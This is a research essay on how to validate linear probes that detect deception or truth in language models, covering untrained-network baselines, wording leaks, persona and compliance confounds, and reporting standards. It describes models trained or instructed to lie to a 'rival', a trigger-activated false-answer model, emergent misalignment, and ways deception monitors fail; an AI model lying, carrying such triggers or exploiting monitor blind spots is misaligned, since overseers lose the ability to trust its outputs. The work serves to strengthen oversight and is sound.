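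Other datasets leak more label information. The six features score 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers in which the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. They score 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical dataset of the same kind.

A probe on an untrained network should be able to use much of this information, because a linear probe can read the frequency of negation words, and some information about length, from the network's averaged embeddings. An untrained baseline on TruthfulQA could therefore plausibly reach 0.7, and could go higher because the probe can use every word, not just six features. It could also fall short, since a probe with thousands of weights may overfit 1,580 answers.

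This affects how to interpret Zolfaghari's scores of 0.72 to 0.84 before fine-tuning, because those answers also came from TruthfulQA. The two studies selected their answers differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, if a probe scores 0.75 on TruthfulQA, most of its advantage over guessing may come from wording.

Namjoo and colleagues reduced the leak by removing the question pairs that most strengthened the surface pattern, which left 476 pairs and lowered the classifier's AUROC to 0.528. A truth probe that does equally well on this smaller set can't depend much on those six features, although it could still use other words.

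### A prediction for deception data

When the instructions determine the label, the algebra of untrained networks implies that a probe on such a network should score high on held-out examples from the same dataset and average about 0.5 on a dataset with different instructions and scenarios. This prediction was made without an experiment on random weights, and no published result has confirmed it.

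In the simplified model, a difference-in-means probe trained on instruction pairs finds the direction e_dishonest − e_honest. How well it ranks texts about new facts depends on s, which is how much of the instruction word reaches the activation, and on how much the facts' own words vary. Suppose the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and the part of the activation that varies between facts has a typical length v. Then

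AUROC ≈ Φ(√d × s / v)

For example, a text might have 56 tokens, the last 7 of which are the reply, with activations averaged over those 7. If one layer of even attention contributes as much as the embeddings, about 1/53 of the instruction word reaches each reply token, so s is about 0.019. The average of seven random embeddings has a length v of about 0.38. With 4,096 dimensions, √d × s / v is about 3.2 and the AUROC is above 0.999. If attention contributed only a tenth as much, the AUROC would be about 0.63. The predicted AUROC therefore depends on the size of the random weights, and step-0 weights may give a different result from weights matched to the trained model.

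On a new dataset, "honest" and "dishonest" no longer mark the two classes. The difference between their random vectors has no systematic relation to other words' vectors, so the probe weights those words arbitrarily. Swapping the two vectors would produce an equally likely random network whose probe points the opposite way, so the AUROC should average 0.5 over many random networks. A single network could score much higher or lower, as random directions did on the denials of knowledge, if a few common words separate the classes.

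A network that keeps its trained embeddings may do better if words related to "dishonest", such as "hide" and "fake", are more common in the deceptive transcripts.

The new dataset also has to differ in more than topic. Nyoma's probe moved from geography to science and history, but all three subjects used the same fiction-game template, so an untrained network could plausibly score near 1.0 on each. The training data for one of the probes in Cooney has a partial safeguard, because the model sometimes lies and then denies it. The answer "no" to a question about lying therefore follows both honest replies and lies. The system prompts still differ, though, and an untrained network could use that difference.

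If the prediction is right, the scores in the studies above differ greatly as evidence of learning. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on instruction pairs and tested on other scenarios, so their untrained baseline should average about 0.5, and nearly all of the probe's advantage over guessing would come from training. The scores of at least 0.993 that Natarajan and colleagues report within datasets are more doubtful evidence, because topic or wording can reveal the label even where the instructions don't determine it. In the sandbagging data, for instance, the model is told to fail only on questions about dangerous knowledge, so the deceptive answers are mostly about weapons and the honest ones about ordinary exam subjects.

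The large gaps between familiar and new datasets fit this account, but they come from trained networks and may have other causes. Testing the prediction would require one set of instruction pairs, one unrelated deception dataset and a few dozen copies of a model with random weights. If the copies scored near 0.5 on held-out instruction pairs, that would mean random attention carries much less of the prompt than the simplified model implies. If they averaged well above 0.5 on the unrelated dataset, the two datasets would probably share some wording that marks the deceptive class.

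## What a probe that beats an untrained network may still be reading

A deception probe might score 0.95 on unfamiliar scenarios while its untrained baseline stays near 0.5. Nearly all of the probe's performance would then depend on the language model's training, but the probe could still be detecting something other than deception. A probe on a random network can use little beyond words, positions and lengths. Training adds many features, such as how likely a sentence is, whether a reply follows instructions and what a fictional speaker would believe. Any of these can correlate with honesty in a small dataset.

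### Combinations that match truth in the training data

The exclusive-or experiment on LLaMA-2-13B showed that training can make even seemingly pointless combinations of features decodable. A probe can pick up one of these combinations instead of the intended feature, because some of them match the label on every training example. For example, the exclusive-or of "true" and "negated" is the same as truth in city statements without negation, but the opposite of truth in negated ones.

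Suppose a model represents truth as 1 or −1 along one direction, and this exclusive-or as s or −s along a perpendicular direction. A difference-in-means probe trained on ordinary statements then has weights (2, 2s).

| Statement | Truth | Exclusive-or | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true | 1 | s | 2 + 2s² |
| Ordinary, false | −1 | −s | −2 − 2s² |
| Negated, true | 1 | −s | 2 − 2s² |
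| Negated, false | −1 | s | −2 + 2s² |

The probe separates true from false ordinary statements perfectly for any value of s. It ranks true negated statements above false ones if s is less than 1, ties them if s is 1, and ranks false ones above true ones if s is greater than 1.

A reply in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, the online discussion of the experiment, argues that s should usually be small because features that a model uses directly should vary more than combinations of them. This would explain why probes often transfer to new data.

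Whether this holds depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B's activations lay along a direction that flips with negation and how much lay along one that does not. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1. Variation grows with the square of a feature's strength, so s² is the ratio of these shares, about 3.8, and the probe should get negated statements backwards. Probes from layers 4 to 10 did, with AUROCs near 0 on negated statements and near 1 on ordinary ones. The two shares were about equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction that does not flip dominated and the probes transferred well.

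An untrained copy of this model would probably score about 0.5 on the ordinary statements, as it did on Bao and colleagues' animal statements. A probe on the trained model's early layers could therefore score almost 0.5 higher while detecting only whether a city and a country belong together. Testing the probe on negated statements reveals this problem.

### New tasks and new instructions

Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right, but mostly not along the direction that worked for two cities.

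Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did much worse on equations with two or three. Yet the same probe averaged 0.96 on the simpler factual statements. That score is hard to explain by shared wording, since equations and sentences about cities have almost no words in common.

Instructions in the prompt also changed the direction that probes found. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple factual statements, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in some layers. Adding the question raised the one-operation probe's average on factual statements from 0.96 to 1.0.

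These failures have more than one possible cause. Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the harder questions. Their results show that researchers should test a truth probe on the kinds of statements and prompts they plan to use it on, but don't show that the models lack a more general representation of truth.

### True answers and prescribed answers

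A probe can also fail because its training data never separates the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally but give a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
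| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies has the same training labels as a probe for the prescribed answer, so the two are the same probe. In conversations with rivals, the two sets of labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied to every rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies then averaged 0.006 at the final layer over three training runs, and 0.000 with two altered versions of the training. A new probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The secret bit was therefore still there, and the first probe's low scores don't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

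The prescribed answer is the secret bit when the speaker is an ally and the opposite bit when the speaker is a rival. This is an exclusive-or, so the earlier algebra may explain this reversal too. In the middle layers, the ally-trained probe ranked rival conversations correctly. Its ranking reversed only in later layers, where the model is about to produce its answer and the prescribed answer may dominate the activations.

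The control uses matched pairs of conversations in which the prompt changes only from "ally" to "rival" and the truth label stays the same. Jayabahu's comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on both kinds of conversation, because the probe trained on both also had about twice as many examples. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may also have no labelled lies to train a probe on.

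An untrained baseline could be misleading in this game. The bit is a word in the prompt, and random attention would carry a trace of it to the last token in the same way for allies and rivals. A probe trained on allies in a random network could therefore score well above 0.5 on rivals. The increment over the baseline would then be strongly negative, even though the trained network still contains the bit.

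For the same reason, the score of 1.000 may only reflect a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version where the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The model sometimes has to identify the larger and sometimes the smaller, so no simple sum of the two ingredients gives the answer. In Gemma, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is better evidence of computation, although none of the models lied reliably in this version.

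### An apparent effect of how the model learned to lie

Jayabahu also compared models that had learned to lie through reward training with models that were only told to lie. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 after reward training but between 0.985 and 0.998 with the instruction. Reward training seemed to have changed the model's representation of truth in a way that the instruction had not.

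But the two versions also behaved differently. The instructed model lied to rivals 73.5% of the time and gave allies the correct answer 90.2% of the time, whereas the reward-trained model lied to every rival. Jayabahu therefore found eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both versions always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals. The probe scored 0.000 on both versions in every pair.

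A smaller difference remained three tokens before the answer, but in the opposite direction, with the reward-trained models scoring 0.12 higher on average. Llama had no matched pair, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect in that model. It also doesn't show that unequal lying caused the original difference, because how often a model lied did not reliably predict its probe score across Jayabahu's experiments.

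Retraining a probe for every condition can also create misleading differences between conditions. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to lie and gave them to the same Llama model. When each version had its own probe, trained on conversations with allies, the scores on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When Jayabahu used one version's probe on the other 14, the scores ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfectly accurate on allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, the version's own probe scored 0.080 and the shared probe scored 0.986.

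Keeping one probe fixed isn't always better than retraining it. A probe trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on a Gemma model that had to infer the bit, while a retrained probe reached 1.000. A study that compares a model before and after fine-tuning should therefore report results for both the original probe and a retrained one.

### Probes that follow instructions or personas

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether earlier probes detect falsehoods that a model asserts in character. They wrote prompts for 15 personas and about 100 questions for each. The personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once in character. Filtering left 8,916 responses.

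The original prompts reveal the label, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. The researchers therefore built a matched version that puts both answers after the persona prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model considers a wrong answer more likely.
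- In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs on Llama for six of the earlier probes and for a new one from the same study.

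| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
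| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Chat statements and ordered wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The matched prompts had the largest effect on the "Did you lie?" probe, whose score fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of the instruction-pair probe, a version of Apollo Research's, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Neither drop would be visible on the original prompts, where a probe can succeed by detecting the persona.

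The compliance test was even harder, and all six earlier probes in the table scored wrong answers that obeyed the rule higher than correct answers that broke it. The only earlier probe that did well, at 0.956, came from the model's answers to "Are you being deceptive?" and scored 0.000 on persona belief. A preference for one kind of bracket could affect an individual probe, but it seems unlikely to explain why so many differently trained probes failed in the same direction. A random network can't detect whether a reply obeys an instruction, so subtracting its score would not remove this confusion between compliance and correctness.

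The new probe was trained partly on questions where the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, so truth and compliance conflict. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 on the personas is more impressive because it wasn't trained on them. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

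The study counts any reply that contradicts the assistant's usual answer as a lie, so it marks a probe that follows the persona's beliefs as wrong. That definition is sensible for a monitor meant to protect users from false statements.

### Truth and likelihood

Language models often assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones, so a truth probe may track likelihood instead of truth. On Llama, the probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.982 on the likelihood test, which suggests that likelihood explains little of its performance there. It is harder to tell which one a probe tracks after fine-tuning, which can change both the probabilities a model assigns and how it represents truth.

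Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied similar probes to models playing historical figures in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* For each of 15 personas, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin. They compared these with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Both kinds of statement are false today, so present-day truth cannot explain a difference between them.

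On a scale where false statements score 0 on average and true ones score 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of falsehoods that the persona believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these claims 14% of the time. Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time.

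The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. It raised the probe scores of falsehoods that deny or praise historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of false claims across a wider range of topics. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this training changes what the model represents as true, but they acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence. A model trained on harmful material may assign such statements a higher probability. Running the likelihood test on the fine-tuned model would help separate these explanations.

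The truth probe was not just predicting what a persona would say. Another probe separated the falsehoods the persona would accept from those it would reject with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). The truth probe also gave the two kinds of falsehood similar average scores. These results don't address likelihood in general.

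Adding 32 biographical questions and answers about a persona to the prompt opened a gap of 0.88, on the probe's own scale, between the falsehoods the persona would accept and those it would reject. In control prompts, facts about other personas produced a gap of 0.67 and unrelated encyclopaedia facts produced one of about 0.33, so much of the effect did not depend on the particular persona.

With retrained probes, Open Character Training appeared to lower the scores of modern truths that the persona's era rejected. The probe from the model before fine-tuning did not confirm this, and the truth direction had rotated considerably, so the retrained probes alone would have made the evidence look stronger than it is. Sturgeon and colleagues may still be right about the change, because the fine-tuned model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original.

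### What interventions add

Intervening on a direction can show whether it affects the model's answers, which a probe score cannot show. But a direction that affects answers may not represent truth. It could instead represent the answer the model was instructed to give or the model's tendency to comply, and changing either would also change what the model writes.

Jayabahu tested two directions in Gemma with an instruction to lie. When the secret bit was 1, adding different amounts of the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%. The direction trained on both roles detected truth much better, but moved that share only between 37% and 52%. When the bit was 0, adding the direction trained on both roles produced no truthful answers, so it may just have pushed the model towards answering "1". Adding the same amount in every conversation can't show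 whether a direction does this or changes how the model uses the truth.

More flexible interventions can appear to work even on random networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method that tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Their main language task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then answers with the other person's name.

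To test whether the network follows the algorithm, the researcher runs the network on two sentences and copies the part of the activation thought to hold this variable from one run into the other. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change as the algorithm predicts. Before copying, the researcher uses a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert the activation into new coordinates, so that only some of them can be copied. The researcher trains this map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions.

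With a nonlinear map, this procedure reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every checkpoint of the largest model, although that model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. The map was evidently flexible enough to perform the computation that was being credited to the network. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model.

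Sutter and colleagues also prove that, if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm can be matched to any network that meets certain conditions. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this is almost certain to hold for random transformers. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The Pythia results are more worrying in practice, because the researchers did learn the maps and tested them on held-out sentences.

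Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result but assumes that the network represents the relevant information linearly. Even with linear maps, earlier studies sometimes found above-chance accuracy on random models. Adding a fixed direction, as Marks and Tegmark did, leaves less room for error because it doesn't train a map to produce the desired answers. When an intervention uses a trained map, repeating the whole procedure on random copies of the network shows how much of the apparent success the map can produce by itself.

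## Whether the untrained baseline should be required, and how to report it

No published deception probe seems to have been tested against an untrained baseline, so requiring one would change what nearly every study has to report. Supporters argue that without it nobody can tell what a model learned. Critics object that the test is too easy to pass, that a random network is the wrong comparison, or that a probe only has to detect deception.

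### The case for a requirement

The idea of an untrained baseline comes from research on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed randomising a network's weights and checking whether the map changes. The paper gives the example of the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes when the weights do. If a map looks the same with random weights, it can't show what the network learned.

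*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this reasoning to probes. Comparing a probe with random guessing doesn't separate what the model computes from what is already in its input, so the paper focuses on how much better a probe does on the trained network than on an untrained one. Heap and colleagues also call for routine randomised baselines, because without them it is hard to tell whether a feature comes from learning.

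*From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its best probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed, 53 points higher than probes trained on shuffled labels (10.6%). But a probe on the token embeddings reached 54.5%, and a classifier that used only word counts, weighted towards distinctive words, reached 54.6%, so the layers added about nine points. Both comparisons are correct, but a reader who saw only the 53-point gap would greatly overestimate what the layers contribute.

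Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran an untrained baseline on OLMo 3 32B. They added a vector to the activations of one of nine sentences and trained a probe to find the altered sentence. The probe was right 99.1% of the time on the final base model and 37.2% of the time on the untrained network (step 0), while chance is 11.1%. Training therefore accounts for about 70% of the above-chance score. Shuffled labels gave 11.3% at step 0, so a study with only that control would have missed the random network's contribution.

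In three other random networks, a probe could still locate a stronger disturbance after 256 further tokens, with 21.5% accuracy compared with 10.9% when there was no disturbance. The trained model's own answers correctly identify the altered sentence in 89.6% of cases. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the model's success need not mean it has broad access to its own computation, because the location is so easy to decode.

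### Why passing is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. In its simplest example, a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone leaves the output unchanged because the other is enough. One researcher could conclude that the network works through A and another that it works through B. Both explanations could easily beat a random network baseline.

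Deception probes have a similar problem, since a probe that tracks obedience to instructions could also score higher on the trained model than on any randomly initialized copy. This is a good reason to add tests that separate obedience from honesty while keeping the baseline, which rules out a different error.

A more serious warning comes from the debate over saliency maps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that a method called guided backpropagation scored poorly on a test that randomised the network's weights. But when they blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured the effect on the classifier, guided backpropagation beat several methods that had scored better on the randomisation test.

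They give two reasons. The randomisation test gives a high score to any map that changes a lot, so a map of pure noise scores very well. Randomising a layer can also change the network less than expected. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, connections carry activations around each block of layers, and the outputs before and after randomisation remained correlated. In that case, a faithful map should also stay similar.

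A rule that rewarded large increments would have a similar flaw, because researchers could raise the increment by weakening the baseline. A strong L2 penalty or very small random weights would often do this. In a fair comparison, the probe on the random network uses the settings that work best for it.

### Whether a random network is a fair comparison

One commenter on Marks's exclusive-or experiment argued that a network with randomised weights was a poor test of the explanation Marks wanted to rule out. The commenter thought that a trained model learns general representations that make many different predictions easy, so a linear probe can decode combinations the model never needed. A random network lacks these representations, so a probe's failure on it is not evidence against this account. The commenter suggested testing the account on earlier layers of the trained model, where the combinations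 should be harder to decode.

The objection is right that if an honesty probe does better on the trained model than on the random copies, training made honesty easier to decode, but perhaps only as a by-product of making almost everything easier to decode. A network without general representations is still the right comparison for testing whether training had that effect.

To show that honesty is special, a researcher could keep the trained network and change the labels. Suppose a probe for honesty scores 0.97, and probes for a hundred meaningless combinations of features average 0.95. The honesty score would be unremarkable, even if probes on random networks scored 0.5 on all these labels.

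If the baseline is an early checkpoint, the result can depend heavily on which checkpoint the researcher picks, though an early checkpoint may seem fairer because it has already learned some general structure. In OLMo 3 32B, the probe for altered sentences reached 98.3% after 8.4 billion training tokens, when the model's own answers were still at chance. The final model's increment is 0.8 points over that checkpoint and 61.9 points over step 0.

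### Monitors and exploratory work

Someone who uses a probe to monitor a model mainly needs it to catch deception without too many false alarms. If it does that on new cases, it may not matter whether the signal comes from training or from the words in the transcript. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) takes a similar approach. It trains its probes on synthetic conversations, tests them on separate datasets and compares them with language models doing the same job. As a lower bound, it uses a classifier based on word statistics, which does significantly worse on the separate datasets.

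*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a test of usefulness can still produce spurious findings if it has no null model and no estimate of uncertainty. This is true, but the null model for a monitor should usually be a text classifier, because a company could deploy one instead of a probe. No company would use a randomly initialized network with 70 billion parameters as a monitor.

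A monitor that detects particular words may fail once the model phrases its lies differently, and tests on existing datasets may not reveal this. A high score from an untrained network on those datasets would be a useful warning of this risk, though it shouldn't disqualify a monitor that works.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Requiring twenty random copies before anyone shares a first plot would be unreasonable, but testing a single copy is often practical even at that stage. Marks tested a shuffled network for an online post, and Maruyama and Pace included a nearly random checkpoint in their exploratory study of harmfulness probes. One copy is enough to detect an untrained score of 0.9. The exemption should end when a paper's title or abstract states that a model represents deception.

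The best rule is therefore to require the baseline only for claims about learning, such as the claim that a model learned to represent honesty. It isn't needed to show that a classifier separates two sets of transcripts.

### Which comparison tests which claim

| Claim | Comparison that tests it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe found a pattern that isn't noise | The same probe trained on shuffled labels | Whether the pattern comes from the text |
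| The activations add to what the wording reveals | A classifier on word counts, length and other surface features | Whether training added it |
| Training made the label decodable | A network with all weights random | Whether the embeddings or the layers are responsible |
| The trained layers made it decodable | Random layers with trained embeddings | Whether the layers represent this concept or one that correlates with it |
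| The structure appeared during a particular stage of training | Checkpoints from before and after that stage | Why it appeared |
| Fine-tuning created it | The model before fine-tuning, on the same transcripts, and a copy fine-tuned on unrelated data | What the model had already learned |
| The probe works as a monitor | New datasets and a text classifier, at an acceptable rate of false alarms | Where the signal comes from |
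| The model uses the information | An intervention on the activations | Whether the direction stands for honesty |

Text classifiers are the closest substitute for an untrained network, and they are simpler to run. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, uses them to judge probes that predict whether a model will refuse a question or make up an answer. Kazei scores each probe by its margin over the best of four classifiers that see only features of the question. The margin was 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, the last of which is within the variation between test splits. Kazei counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that this margin exceeds the noise.

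That standard works well for separating a model's activations from the wording of a question, but it doesn't show that the result comes from learning, because random networks can also beat text classifiers. Similarly, Conneau and colleagues' random LSTM beat averaged word vectors at detecting replaced words. A text classifier also depends on the features the researcher thinks to include. The two comparisons are most informative together, because if the text classifier and the untrained network both score near 0.5, the label probably isn't available from the wording, and a high score on the trained model is strong evidence of learning.

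For fine-tuned models, the original model is a good control, and Al Zami and colleagues ran it on the same transcripts. One of their test models answers falsely whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. A probe on the original model could detect that trigger too, so a high score on the fine-tuned model alone would be weak evidence that it represents lying.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, go further and list which claims a score supports. Their probes are meant to detect malicious instructions planted in web pages that an AI agent reads. When the instructions were in a visible banner, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 but could not reliably distinguish the malicious banner from one of the same size filled with gibberish. When the instructions were in the page's text, the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier using four numbers, including prompt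 length, scored 1.000.

They would let a paper claim that the probe distinguishes clean pages from this attack on this dataset, but not that it detects malicious content. A similar distinction would suit deception research. A study with instruction pairs and no untrained baseline can support the claim that its probe distinguishes replies after honest instructions from replies after dishonest ones, but not yet the claim that the model learned to represent dishonesty.

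### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe and tests it on held-out examples from the same dataset and on a new dataset. They repeat the procedure on 20 random networks and average the scores.

| | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, trained network | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, untrained networks | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Trained score above chance | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Increment | 0.07 | 0.33 |
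| Increment as a share of the above-chance score | 15% | 94% |

The share is

(trained score − untrained score) / (trained score − 0.5)

The lower score of 0.85 is much better evidence of learning than the score of 0.97. On the new dataset, the random networks do little better than guessing, so nearly all of the trained network's advantage over guessing depends on training.

It would be a mistake to read the 15% as the fraction of the probe's signal that the model learned. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so improvements near the top look small. The untrained networks rank 10% of honest–deceptive pairs wrongly and the trained network ranks 3% wrongly, which is 70% fewer mistakes. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, it is also possible to compare the distance between the class averages:

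distance in standard deviations = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal distribution function. On the same dataset, the distance is 2.66 for the trained network and 1.81 for the untrained ones, so the increment is 32% of the total. On the new dataset, the distances are 1.47 and 0.07, so the increment is 95%. The choice of scale barely affects the percentage on the new dataset but changes it a lot on the same dataset, so a paper should give both raw scores alongside any percentage.

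The share can also exceed 100% if the baseline is below chance. It is 135% for the truth probe that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on Pythia-6.9B. When this happens, the researcher should check the split between training and test data before interpreting the increment.

Suppose the scores of the 20 random networks on the new dataset have a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of their average is then 0.08/√20, or about 0.018. With 200 honest and 200 deceptive test examples, the standard error of the trained score is about 0.019. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard error is about 0.026, and the 95% interval for the increment of 0.33 is about 0.28 to 0.38. With only one random network, the baseline could easily have been 0.40 or 0.64, which would have made the increment 0.45 or 0.21.

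### What to report

A study should report these details for both the trained and the untrained networks:

- how it randomised the weights, including their size and whether it kept the trained embeddings
- how many random copies it used and how widely their scores varied
- which tokens the probe reads and how it combines them
- how it chose the layer, and whether it repeated that choice for every copy
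- how it standardised the activations and regularised the probe
- how many examples it used, and how it kept related ones in the same part of the data
- both raw scores, the increment and its uncertainty

Natarajan and colleagues give most of the details about the probe. They average the layer 20 activations over all response tokens except the last five, rescale each entry to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and set the L2 penalty to λ = 1. A researcher could apply the same recipe to a randomly initialized copy of Gemma 2 9B. The best λ may differ for that copy, so choosing it again from the same range of values would be fairer.

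The best score among many layers is usually too high because the scores are noisy. If 29 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.5 and independent errors of 0.03, the highest score averages about 0.56. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but Kazei warns that picking the best layer may by itself produce margins of a point or two. The best layer can also differ between networks. Rubin and colleagues read the trained model at layer 24, but their selection procedure chose layer 60 for the untrained model (step 0). Testing the untrained model only at the trained model's best layer could therefore make the baseline too low.

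*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) adds that researchers should fit and select both probes by the score they report, so a study that reports AUROC shouldn't choose its layers by accuracy. The amount of training data also matters. In the emotion study, going from 80 to 320 examples per emotion raised accuracy from 58.7% to 63.6%, a gain more than half as large as the layers' apparent contribution.

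A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the increment by resampling the test examples with replacement and recalculating the increment each time. The trained network and the random copies should be scored on the same draw, because an unusually easy set of examples tends to raise both scores. Al Zami and colleagues compare their detectors this way, with 1,000 draws. Resampling the random copies as well would include the variation between them in the estimate.

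The paper should also state which sources of variation its interval leaves out. Li and colleagues note that the intervals in their prompt-injection study cover variation in the test examples but not in the probe's training or the split. Such intervals also don't cover variation in the language model's training. On Pythia-6.9B, the truth probe scored 0.835 at step 120,000, 0.783 at step 130,000 and 0.831 at step 143,000, so the choice of checkpoint can change the result by about 0.05.

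### The cost for a large model

An untrained baseline requires no language model training or new transcripts, so most of the work is running randomly initialized copies of the model and fitting the probes.

The four test sets for the Llama-3.3-70B probe contain 2,877 responses, or about 2.9 million tokens if each response and its prompt average 1,000 tokens. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so one pass through the data takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A modern data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 17 minutes, so twenty randomly initialised copies would take less than six chip-hours. The model's weights fill about 140 gigabytes and need at least two typical chips. Fitting probes at all 80 layers of every copy means fitting 1,600 probes, which may take as long as running the networks.

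Smaller models require even less computation. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tested 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and 20 of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its main experiments took about six hours on Apple graphics hardware.

The choice of statistical test can greatly affect how much compute the baseline needs. Testing each of Llama's 80 layers separately with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 1,599 random copies, or about 450 chip-hours. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each copy requires only one test, so 20 copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. This comparison is also fairer because it repeats the layer selection for every copy, and it uses about one-eightieth of the compute.

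Access may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Researchers who run large models through a remote service, as Al Zami and colleagues did, may not be able to load random weights. If a model's design is secret, only its developer can build an untrained copy.
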